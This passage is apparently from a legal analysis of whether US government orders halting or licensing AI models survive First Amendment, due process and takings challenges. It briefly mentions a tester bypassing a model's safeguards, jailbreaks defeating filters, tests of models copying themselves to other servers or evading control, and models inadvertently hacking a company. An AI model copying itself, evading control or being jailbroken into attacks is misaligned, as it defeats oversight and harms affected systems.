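The second step fails if the government is acting against something other than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), a deputy sheriff saw sexual acts and solicitation for prostitution inside an adult bookshop. A New York health law let courts close a building for a year if it was used for prostitution. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, because the illegal conduct had nothing to do with the books. The Court also held that the closure was not a prior restraint, because the owner could sell the same books elsewhere and the order did not depend on what was in them.

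*Arcara* fits some orders to stop an AI model very well. If officials halted a model because its developer had left the weights where foreign spies could steal them, the model's answers would be as irrelevant to the order as the books were in *Arcara*. The case fits less well if officials halt a model because they fear its answers. The books didn't cause the prostitution, but a model that explains how to break into a power company's network does harm through the text it writes. The Court also said it would look more closely at a law that singles out people engaged in expression, as a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper had done. A developer could argue that a licensing law covering only language models does the same.

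The bookshop's owner later won under New York's own constitution, because the state hadn't shown that a narrower remedy would fail. A state that orders a model shut down may therefore face a stricter rule than the federal government does.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would effectively ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court doubted that a rule about corporate ownership directly regulates speech. But it accepted that losing the app would burden the expression of its 170 million American users, and it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because Congress's aim of keeping users' data from China did not depend on what those users said. Officials had also worried that China might secretly manipulate what people saw, but the Court found that Congress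 would have passed the law over data collection alone.

By this reasoning, a government with a real security purpose can take a very popular service offline without meeting strict scrutiny. But TikTok could have kept operating under a new owner with the same videos, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. An order that let a developer restore its model after fixing a specified flaw would be closer to the TikTok law than an indefinite halt would.

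### Halts, licences and bans on research

A halt punishes a developer for what its model has already done, but it also prevents answers the model hasn't yet given. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had barred a newspaper from publishing any more scandalous issues because of what it had already printed, and the Supreme Court held that this was a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the government had seized an adult-entertainment dealer's business and destroyed his stock after he was convicted of obscenity and racketeering. The Court called this punishment, not a prior restraint, because he could still sell other material. A halt imposed because of a model's past political answers would resemble *Near*, while one imposed for poor security would be much closer to *Arcara*.

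A licence requirement applies before release, so it is easier to describe as a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which forbids publication, from an "administrative" one, which requires permission first. Courts allow the administrative kind more readily if it comes with safeguards, most of which come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland agreed that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set three conditions for film censorship:

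- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must then decide promptly.

Later decisions added that a licensing law must give officials clear standards. The Court has also enforced the time limits. In 1968, it struck down Chicago film rules that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. If the hypothetical developer's new model would earn $20 million a day, a 57-day wait would cost the developer $1.14 billion.

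The requirements are looser if the licence does not depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks, the Court held that the *Freedman* procedures were not required. Mark and Scher conclude that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court still required clear standards and an opportunity for effective judicial review.

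An AI licensing law could meet these conditions fairly easily. It could set the tests and pass marks, give the regulator 30 days to decide, and require it to justify any refusal to a judge. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did much less. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was formally a licence requirement, but Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the government's letter "standardless". If a court treated the order as a restraint on the content of speech, the lack of standards alone could defeat it.

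A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend than a rule requiring a licence to release a model. A paper about training methods is plainly speech, and the ban would depend on what the paper explains. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw on that case for their test of a classic prior restraint, which is allowed only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

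*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is the hard case, because the government won. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, whose writer said he had not used any classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article anyway, reasoning that people killed in a nuclear war could not exercise their right to free speech. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information and allows injunctions. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the injunction.

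A government that wanted to suppress an AI paper would need a similar statute and evidence about that particular paper. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction, whereas everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. A paper with tested steps for getting a model to design a pathogen might meet the standard, but a paper on a general advance in training efficiency almost certainly wouldn't, even if the advance brought dangerous models closer. *Progressive* also shows that an injunction achieves little once other people can work out the secret.

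### The level of scrutiny

Even if its procedures are good, a regulator that refuses a licence because of the content of a model's answers normally has to pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for both levels of scrutiny, because safety tests are mostly written in text and the line between content and conduct is unclear. For example, a test of whether a model will explain how to build a biological weapon concerns content, while a test of whether it tries to copy itself to another server looks more like a test of conduct.

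Developers could also argue that safety tests indirectly affect a model's opinions. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious on unrelated subjects. Training a model to pass a safety test might likewise unintentionally change its political answers. This concern is reasonable, but courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny when an effect on speech is unintended, and the government has a good chance of passing it.

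Strict scrutiny is much harder for the government to satisfy, but some laws survive it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful uses of international law, even without evidence of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this would support restrictions on models that could help people make biological weapons. The decision helps their argument, but the law in *Holder* covered only assistance to listed foreign groups and left people free to express the same ideas independently. A restriction on a public model, by contrast, would affect everyone who uses it.

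### Three orders

Suppose the government halts the hypothetical developer's hosted model because it helps with cyberattacks. Officials would say they object to what the model can do, and that everyone remains free to discuss hacking. The stated reason for the June order was similar. According to Rozenshtein, the government's side said a tester had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, one of the two models. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

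The developer would mainly object that a halt stops far more than hacking. If the model answers 100 million requests a day and 1% of them concern computer security, a halt blocks 99 million unrelated answers every day. Under intermediate scrutiny the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option, but it would have to explain why a better filter or a check on users' identities wouldn't be enough. If it had evidence that jailbreaks defeat the filters, a court would probably uphold a short halt, but would become more sceptical if the halt continued after the developer had offered a fix.

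Users could bring their own challenge. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued over the June order on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the lawsuit describes Fable and its outputs as "informational materials". Congress exempted such materials from a separate sanctions statute, partly to protect free access to information. The government did not rely on that statute, so the exemption helps Legion mainly as evidence that access to information deserves protection.

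An order that forbids the release of open weights is easier for the government to defend. Weights are less likely than outputs to count as speech, and users could still get the model's answers if the developer hosted it. The developer could also publish its research and source code. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the government has a good reason to act before release. *Bernstein* would be the developer's closest precedent, since it also involved a licence to publish software, but it concerned code that people read.

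The order would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if it made the model unusable. Rozenshtein compares this to a ban on a video game, which would violate players' rights even if the game's object code isn't speech. A small developer that can't afford to host its model might have a better case than a large one, because an order against releasing the weights would leave the public with no access to the model.

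The government's case is weakest if it halts a model because of the opinions in the model's output. Suppose officials switch off the hypothetical developer's model because its output criticises the President's foreign policy. They can't compare their order to the one in *Arcara*, because they issued it in response to the opinions, and they can't use the reasoning in *TikTok*, because they have no purpose unrelated to content. Courts tolerate viewpoint discrimination less than any other kind of speech regulation, and keeping people from hearing criticism of the President is not a legitimate purpose, let alone a compelling one.

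A court might strike down the order even if it ruled that weights are not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling records of doctors' prescriptions. As Krause reads the decision, the Court assumed that the records were a mere commodity but ruled against the state because the state wanted to suppress drug companies' marketing. The government would answer that human salespeople delivered that marketing. But the users who want to hear the model's criticism and the employees who decided how it should discuss politics are also human.

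Officials who stop a model because they dislike its politics are unlikely to say so in the order. They may cite security instead, and the developer would then have to show that security was a pretext. In *Arcara*, Justice O'Connor wrote separately that the case would have been different if the city had used the health law as an excuse to close a shop for selling indecent books. The most useful evidence of pretext would be that officials left an equally capable rival model running. EFF raised this point against the June order, saying that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. A separate claim, that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its own public statements, doesn't require a court to decide whether a model's output is speech.

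## Notice and hearing for a shutdown order

A developer that loses its free-speech claim can still object to how the government issued the order. This procedural due process claim doesn't require the developer to show that a model's output is speech. But it achieves less, because a court that finds a violation will usually just tell officials to hold the hearing they skipped.

### The developer's interest in running its model

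Due process protects liberty and property that another source of law recognises. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university declined to rehire a lecturer when his one-year contract ended. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in the job, because no statute or contract entitled him to another year.

The developer of a hosted model is in a better position than the lecturer, because it owns the weights and has contracts with its customers. The government's best reply is *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), in which the Court said that a company's assets and goodwill are property but the activity of doing business is not. Officials could argue that a halt leaves the developer with all its assets and interrupts only its sales. That argument would probably fail, because the order forbids the developer to use a particular thing it owns.

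Releasing a model without government permission does little to weaken a developer's claim to notice and a hearing. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the government argued that Ralls had no protected interest in its wind farms because it had bought them without first seeking approval from the committee, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because state law made Ralls the owner when it bought them and seeking approval first was voluntary.

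Under a licensing law, a company's claim to notice and a hearing would be stronger once it had its licence. A state can't suspend a licence that someone needs to earn a living without due process, as the Supreme Court held in a 1971 case about a clergyman's driving licence. An applicant still waiting for a licence has a much weaker claim. Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of a licensing scheme negligible, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. That advice matters most for a model that is already running inside the company while its public release awaits approval.

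### When a halt deprives the developer of something

A temporary loss of property is still a deprivation. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials repossessed a stove and other household goods, even though the buyers could recover them by posting a bond. A two-day halt of a model therefore counts as a deprivation, although its length affects how much process the developer gets.

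The government owes a hearing only when it singles someone out. In 1915, the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing from any of the owners, because it is impractical to hear everyone affected by such a broad rule. If Congress suspended every model trained with more than 10^27 operations, developers would have no right to individual hearings. If the rule covered only one company's model, that company could object that it was really an order, which would require a hearing.

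Users probably have no right to a hearing either. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying a nursing home it considered substandard, and the residents demanded a hearing because they would have to move. The Court held that they had no right to one because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that had built its records system on an AI model would be in much the same position if the model were shut down.

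### The Mathews factors

Courts decide how much process is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits for four years when officials decided, from a questionnaire and his doctors' reports, that he was no longer disabled. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
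2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedures, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that disability decisions usually depend on written medical reports, so an oral hearing before benefits stopped would add little. He had also been able to answer in writing, and would receive all the missed payments if he later won. A developer ordered to shut down a system can't count on being compensated for its losses, so in that respect its private interest is weightier than Eldridge's.

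The parties in an AI case will probably argue most about the second factor. A log showing that a model wrote working attack code is a bit like a medical report, in that engineers can dispute it in writing. It is harder to judge on paper whether the code would have helped a real attacker, or whether a new filter has solved the problem. The developer could repeat the test in front of officials, which might take only a few hours.

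Due process doesn't always require a full hearing before the government acts. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court held that a public employer must tell a permanent employee the charges, explain the evidence and let him respond before it fires him, but can hold the full hearing afterwards. Before ordering a model shut down, officials might do the equivalent by showing the developer's engineers the test results and hearing their reply on a secure video call.

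### Acting first and hearing the company later

In an emergency, the government can act without prior notice or a hearing. The leading case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors considered 47 barrels of poultry rotten and told the warehouse company storing them to hand them over for destruction. The company replied that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for another three months in cold storage. The Supreme Court held that the city could destroy dangerous food without a hearing first. If the inspectors were wrong, the owner could sue them afterward.

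A halt is milder than what Chicago wanted to do, because the developer keeps the weights and can restart the model. But the poultry's owner could later ask a jury to decide a fairly simple question, whether the meat was rotten. A developer may find it much harder to prove that no attack was imminent when the model was halted.

Three later cases show how soon the hearing must follow. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), coal companies challenged a statute that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Court upheld the scheme, partly because the statute defined the danger in fairly objective terms. An inspector had to find that a reasonable person would expect the problem to cause serious harm before the operator could fix it.

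In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for him because the law set no date for the hearing and he might have served the whole suspension before getting one.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed the longest delay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The statute gave the agency 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The Court unanimously upheld this 90-day timetable, largely because the grand jury had independently found probable cause, which made a baseless suspension less likely.

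A government can't rely on *Mallen* alone to justify making a company wait 90 days for a decision after its model is shut down. Unless someone outside the agency has examined the evidence, the five days in *Hodel* are a safer guide. But the courts haven't set a general limit, and a complicated technical dispute could justify a few weeks.

### Evidence that the government wants to keep secret

A hearing is of little use to a developer that doesn't know what it has to answer. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. In 2012, President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. Ralls had already made a presentation to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and answered its questions, but had never seen the evidence against it.

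The appeals court held that this was not enough. Before the President took its property, Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence behind the decision and a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could receive that process, but didn't return the wind farms. The parties settled in 2015.

How much *Ralls* helps an AI developer depends on how officials learned of the danger. If they ran a public model on unclassified prompts, they would normally have to show the developer the prompts and the answers. If an intelligence agency had intercepted hackers discussing the model, the developer might learn only that classified evidence existed. Officials could also be tempted to classify the prompts. They would have a fair argument if a working jailbreak would help attackers, but it is a weak argument for withholding the prompts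 from the company that has to fix the flaw.

### Emergency orders in other industries and in the FRONTIER Act

Regulators in several dangerous industries already issue shutdown orders that take effect before a hearing. The most detailed proposal for AI is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. The table compares the bill's emergency orders with four existing powers.

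| Regulator | Trigger | Notice beforehand | Time to a hearing or ruling | Who bears the burden | Review in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: Federal Aviation Administration, suspending a certificate | An emergency affecting air safety | Not required | 5 days from a request for a ruling on whether there is an emergency; 60 days from an appeal for a final decision | The agency, at the final hearing | Federal appeals court |
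| Food: Food and Drug Administration, suspending a facility's registration | Reasonable probability that its food will cause serious harm or death | Not required | Informal hearing within 2 business days of the order | The statute is silent | Ordinary suit in a federal trial court |
| Surface mining: Interior Department | Imminent danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm | Not required | 5 days from a request for temporary relief | The agency makes an initial case, which the operator must then disprove | Federal trial court |
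| Nuclear power: Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Public health, safety or interest requires immediate action, or the violation was wilful | Not required | Quick ruling on a request to lift the order's immediate effect; no fixed date for the full hearing | The commission's staff | Federal appeals court |
| AI: Commerce Department, under the July FRONTIER text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | The Secretary of Commerce | Federal trial court in Washington, normally only after a final order |

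The FRONTIER Act would give an AI developer more protection before a shutdown order than any of the four existing powers. After the order, though, the developer might wait a month for a hearing, compared with two business days for a peanut butter factory.

#### The trigger

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Information that anyone can find elsewhere in similar form doesn't count. A developer could therefore defeat an order based on weapons advice by showing that a textbook already contained similar advice.

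The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be present, so the disaster itself could be years away. That is looser than the mining statute in *Hodel*, which required that harm be likely to occur before the operator could fix the problem. A court could read the bill more strictly to avoid constitutional doubts, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

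A rival bill from July sets an even looser standard, at least as reporters describe it. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could shut down systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm". The bill's bipartisan sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. A model may be capable of serious harm for years without doing any, so its capability alone is a poor reason to skip a prior hearing.

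#### How long an order lasts

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. If he decided there was no time for notice, he would have to explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would last at most 45 days.

To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional one was still in force. The final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding based on current facts each time. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

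An order could cover only part of what a model does. The Secretary might block access for certain groups of users, or allow the model to run only with a specified safeguard. This flexibility helps the government under *Mathews*, because a mistaken order harms a developer less if it is narrow. But an order would also normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so it could stop the developer's next product too.

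#### The expedited hearing

The developer would have ten days from receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. If the hypothetical developer asked on the day it received the order, the halt could cost it $600 million before the decision. It might do better to ask the Secretary to rescind the order, because he would have to answer within 14 days, during which the halt could cost $280 million. The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof for a request to rescind.

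The government bears the burden at the hearing. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as the burden of "justifying the order", but the text requires only that "adequate evidence" support it. Nuclear regulation uses the same phrase for orders that take immediate effect, where it means roughly the same as probable cause in criminal law. If courts gave it that meaning here, the Secretary could win even if the danger was less likely than not.

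The bill would require the Secretary to give the developer "all information" on which he relied, whereas *Ralls* requires only the unclassified part. The hearing clause has no exception for classified material, although another clause lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex. The omission looks like an oversight, and the government would surely resist handing over intelligence reports. The sponsors could provide for an unclassified summary, or let lawyers with security clearances see the classified material.

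The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, who might therefore work for the person who issued the order. The Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), when a Wisconsin medical board both investigated a doctor and ruled on his licence. The arrangement still isn't ideal, because the officer might have an incentive to defend the order. In aviation, the appeal goes to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no such incentive.

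Despite these weaknesses, a court would probably uphold the hearing provisions against a facial challenge. Even a developer that waited the full ten days to apply would have a decision 40 days after the order, less than half the time allowed in *Mallen*. The bill also requires licensed auditors to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on an auditor's report would have some of the independent support that the grand jury provided in *Mallen*.

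But a developer would need such an auditor only if, over 36 months, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The hypothetical developer spent $1 billion on training, so it would probably fall below the spending threshold. If so, an order against it could rest entirely on the department's own judgement.

#### Review in court

The federal trial court in Washington would review final orders and could set one aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

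Provisional orders are the bill's biggest due process problem. No court could review one before the Secretary had issued a final order. If he let the provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the hypothetical developer would have lost $900 million, and on a literal reading no court could ever decide whether the facts had justified the halt.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That exception might not cover a developer that accepted the section as constitutional but claimed the Secretary had denied it notice without good reason. In *Ralls*, the statute also barred courts from reviewing the President's action, but the judges heard the due process claim because Congress hadn't clearly excluded it. Courts would probably try to read the FRONTIER Act the same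 way. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing any constitutional claim, including claims about a single order.

Section 8 would also protect developers by being the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any order issued on that ground outside Section 8, though the government might avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as export control.

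Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill would also let the government block dangerous models. In the SAFE AI Act draft, the emergency power would take effect early, which raises the risk of error under *Mathews* because the government might order the first halts before it had published standards for judging models.

### Fines and the right to a jury

A developer that ignored an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. This may do little to deter the hypothetical developer. If a court counted one violation a day, the developer would pay up to $10 million a day while earning $20 million from keeping its model running. The government would have to rely on a court injunction, which the bill makes easy to get, and on the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

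The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil cases of the type that common-law courts heard, and companies can invoke it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used its own judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish him and the claim closely resembled common-law fraud.

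Agencies can still impose some fines after *Jarkesy*. In *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Court had allowed them for breaches of workplace safety rules, which created duties unknown to the common law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case without overruling it. An agency that fined a developer for disobeying a shutdown order would rely on *Atlas Roofing*. If it fined the developer for carelessly releasing a dangerous model, the claim would look more like negligence, an old common-law wrong.

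Appeals courts then disagreed about whether an agency can impose a fine that it has to sue to collect. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Two other circuits upheld similar fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued. In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases.

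The July FRONTIER text doesn't depend on the answer, because it gives the Commerce Department no power to fine anyone for disobeying an emergency order. The Attorney General would have to sue in federal court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), which concerned daily fines for filling in wetlands, a jury would decide whether the developer had violated the order, and the judge would set the amount of any fine. *Jarkesy* wouldn't give the developer a jury on the halt itself, since an order to stop isn't a fine.

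The jury's role would still be small. In a penalty case, the developer cannot challenge the validity of a final order under the bill, so the jury might decide only whether the model was running. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a similar limit on a meat seller who broke wartime price controls, because he could have challenged the controls in a separate court. That reasoning would not cover a developer prosecuted for ignoring a provisional order that no court could review, and a judge would be very reluctant to send an engineer to prison for ignoring one.

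### Halts of two days, 19 days and a year

A hypothetical example shows how the length of a halt changes the balance. Suppose 20% of emergency orders are mistaken and a hearing would catch half of those mistakes, saving the developer an average of 10% of its losses from a halt. Suppose also that each day the model runs carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Delaying a halt by one day to hold a hearing then costs the public $10 million on average.

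A two-day halt costs the developer $40 million. A prior hearing would save it $4 million on average, but waiting for one would cost $10 million, so the government should act first. Courts don't normally make this calculation, but they would very likely reach the same result if officials had specific evidence that an attack was being prepared. If officials had known about the flaw for three weeks, however, they could have called the developer without delaying the shutdown, and a court would want to know why they didn't.

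A 19-day halt costs the developer $380 million. A prior hearing now saves $38 million, or $28 million after subtracting the cost of a day's delay. A hearing that ends on the third day of the halt saves $32 million and exposes the public to no extra danger. This is the best argument for halting first and holding the hearing afterward, but it works only if the hearing comes quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit, a 19-day halt could be over before the Secretary decided anything.

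The developer would compare itself to the trainer in *Barchi*, who might have served his whole suspension before getting a hearing. The Secretary would answer that the bill, unlike New York's law, sets a deadline, requiring him to consider within 14 days any request to rescind the order. A court would probably accept this answer if officials had shown the developer their evidence and considered its reply in the first few days. If they had gone 19 days without giving reasons, the developer should win, though a hearing might do it little good once the model was back online.

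A year-long shutdown would cost the developer $7.3 billion, nearly three-quarters of its value, and rivals' models would have replaced its own by the end. Regulators sometimes keep dangerous products out of use for that long. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, and neither reactor restarted until 1989. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes.

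Both regulators could identify a specific failure and say what had to change. An AI regulator would need to do the same, because an emergency can't justify a year without a full hearing. The developer should be able to question the government's experts, present its own tests and get a decision from someone who didn't issue the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a year-long halt would normally take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The bill guarantees a hearing only on the provisional order. The developer could challenge each renewal in court, but the judge would normally review the Secretary's reasons without holding a new trial, and the last hearing might have been 11 months earlier. The developer may have completely rebuilt its safeguards since then. A hearing before each renewal would not delay the shutdown, because the model would already be off.

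## Whether the government must pay for a shutdown

A developer whose model stays off after a fair hearing can still claim that the halt is a taking. Under *Monsanto* and *Knick*, courts seldom block a taking if the owner can sue for payment later, so a successful claim would usually lead to compensation for a federal halt without preventing it.

### Where a developer would sue

Takings claims against the United States for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides them without a jury. The owner has six years to sue. But a federal statute bars that court from hearing a claim while the owner has an earlier suit over the same facts pending elsewhere, so a developer that first asks another court to lift the halt would normally have to finish that case before claiming compensation. If the developer wins compensation, the money usually comes from a permanent Treasury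 fund for judgments, so the agency that ordered the halt may bear little of the cost.

The developer could still get an injunction on other grounds, such as the agency's lack of legal authority. In 1952, steel companies won one against President Truman's seizure of their mills, although the government argued that they could sue for compensation instead. According to the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that argument because it doubted that owners could recover for an unlawful seizure and thought the loss would be very hard to measure. An AI developer could also argue that its loss would be hard to measure, because nobody can say exactly how many customers would switch to a rival during a halt and never return.

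Under *Knick*, an owner can sue a city or county in federal court as soon as it takes property, but states are generally immune from claims for money there. If California ordered the halt, the developer would normally have to seek payment in California's own courts. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the Supreme Court let landowners whose property had flooded because of a highway barrier pursue their claims under Texas law. It didn't decide whether the Fifth Amendment by itself lets an owner sue a state for money. A judge has a much better reason to block a state's order if the state offers no way to get paid, as the tobacco companies' victory in *Philip Morris* showed.

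### Orders that forbid a use

Courts are far less willing to award compensation when the government stops an owner from using property than when it takes the property over. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), Kansas had banned alcoholic drinks, leaving a brewer with a $10,000 brewery that was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that a valid ban on a use that harms public health, morals or safety is not a taking. The same reasoning could apply to the shutdown of an AI model that most people use harmlessly, because the brewer could also have argued that most of his beer did no harm.

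The closest precedent for an AI halt is probably a wartime order to close gold mines. In October 1942, the War Production Board told nonessential gold mines to stop new work within a week and nearly all other work within 60 days. The Board hoped that miners and equipment would move to copper mines. The order lasted almost 33 months, and the government later estimated that the owners' claims could cost it $30 million to $60 million.

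In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court denied the gold mine owners compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold. The majority admitted that disappointingly few miners had moved to copper mines, but held that this didn't make the shutdown order a taking.

A developer's best answer to *Central Eureka* is that the country was at war. The majority said it was reluctant to require payment for wartime restrictions, which it considered minor compared with the loss of life in war. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that closing the mines had the same practical effect as temporarily taking possession of them. The government could reply that the gold mines were harmless. If it owed nothing for closing them, it has a good argument against paying to halt a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

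A licensing requirement weakens the developer's claim further. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a plant in South Carolina in 1971 to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. It had a construction permit but needed a second licence to operate. President Carter feared that other countries would use recovered plutonium to make nuclear weapons, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering most such licences. The owners sued for $500 million in the U.S. Claims Court, in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

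The owners lost in the trial court and on appeal. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), the appeals court ruled against them because nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and because they had built the plant knowing that the commission might refuse them a licence. Officials had encouraged the project but hadn't promised a licence. The trial court also considered the claim premature because the owners had never pressed for a final decision, even after President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981.

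An AI developer has a better claim today than Allied-General had, because it can train and release a model without a federal licence. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a developer that spent $1 billion on training before getting approval would take much the same risk as the plant's owners took.

Suppliers and customers would find it even harder to recover their losses. In the Federal Circuit's *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), a company that had built an expensive fleet to carry used fuel to the South Carolina plant also lost its case. A data centre that had bought special equipment for a halted model would be in a similar position.

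### Orders that take property over

The government normally has to pay if it takes control of a business, even briefly. In 1943, it seized coal mines for about five months to prevent a strike. Pewee Coal's managers ran the company's mine as the government's agents and put up signs calling it United States property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and upheld an award of $2,241.46 for operating losses.

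*Horne*, the raisin case, applies the same distinction to personal property. The government had demanded 47% of growers' crops in one year and 30% in the next. The Supreme Court accepted that a limit on raisin production might have cost the growers just as much without being an automatic taking, but held that the government must pay when it takes the raisins for itself. Federal nuclear law draws a similar distinction. As the Justice Department pointed out, it expressly provides for compensation if the commission occupies or operates a private plant.

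An order to switch off a model is much more like the order that closed the gold mines than the seizure of Pewee's mine, because the developer keeps its weights and servers and the government gets no use of them. But if officials made the developer run its model for them, for example to find flaws in government networks, the case would be closer to *Pewee Coal*, and the government would probably owe compensation even for a week of use.

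### The pandemic eviction ban

*Darby* is the strongest recent authority for claimants. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who hadn't paid their rent. The Supreme Court effectively ended the ban in August 2021 because the CDC very probably lacked authority to impose it. When landlords sought compensation, the Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case, holding that an unauthorised order couldn't be a taking by the government. The Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one.

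The majority held that the government can owe compensation for an unlawful order if officials issued it in good faith within their normal duties and Congress hadn't clearly forbidden it. Otherwise, it reasoned, officials could occupy property for months while fighting the owner in court, then refuse to pay because they never had a right to be there. A developer that persuaded a court to strike down a shutdown order might therefore still claim compensation for the days its model was off.

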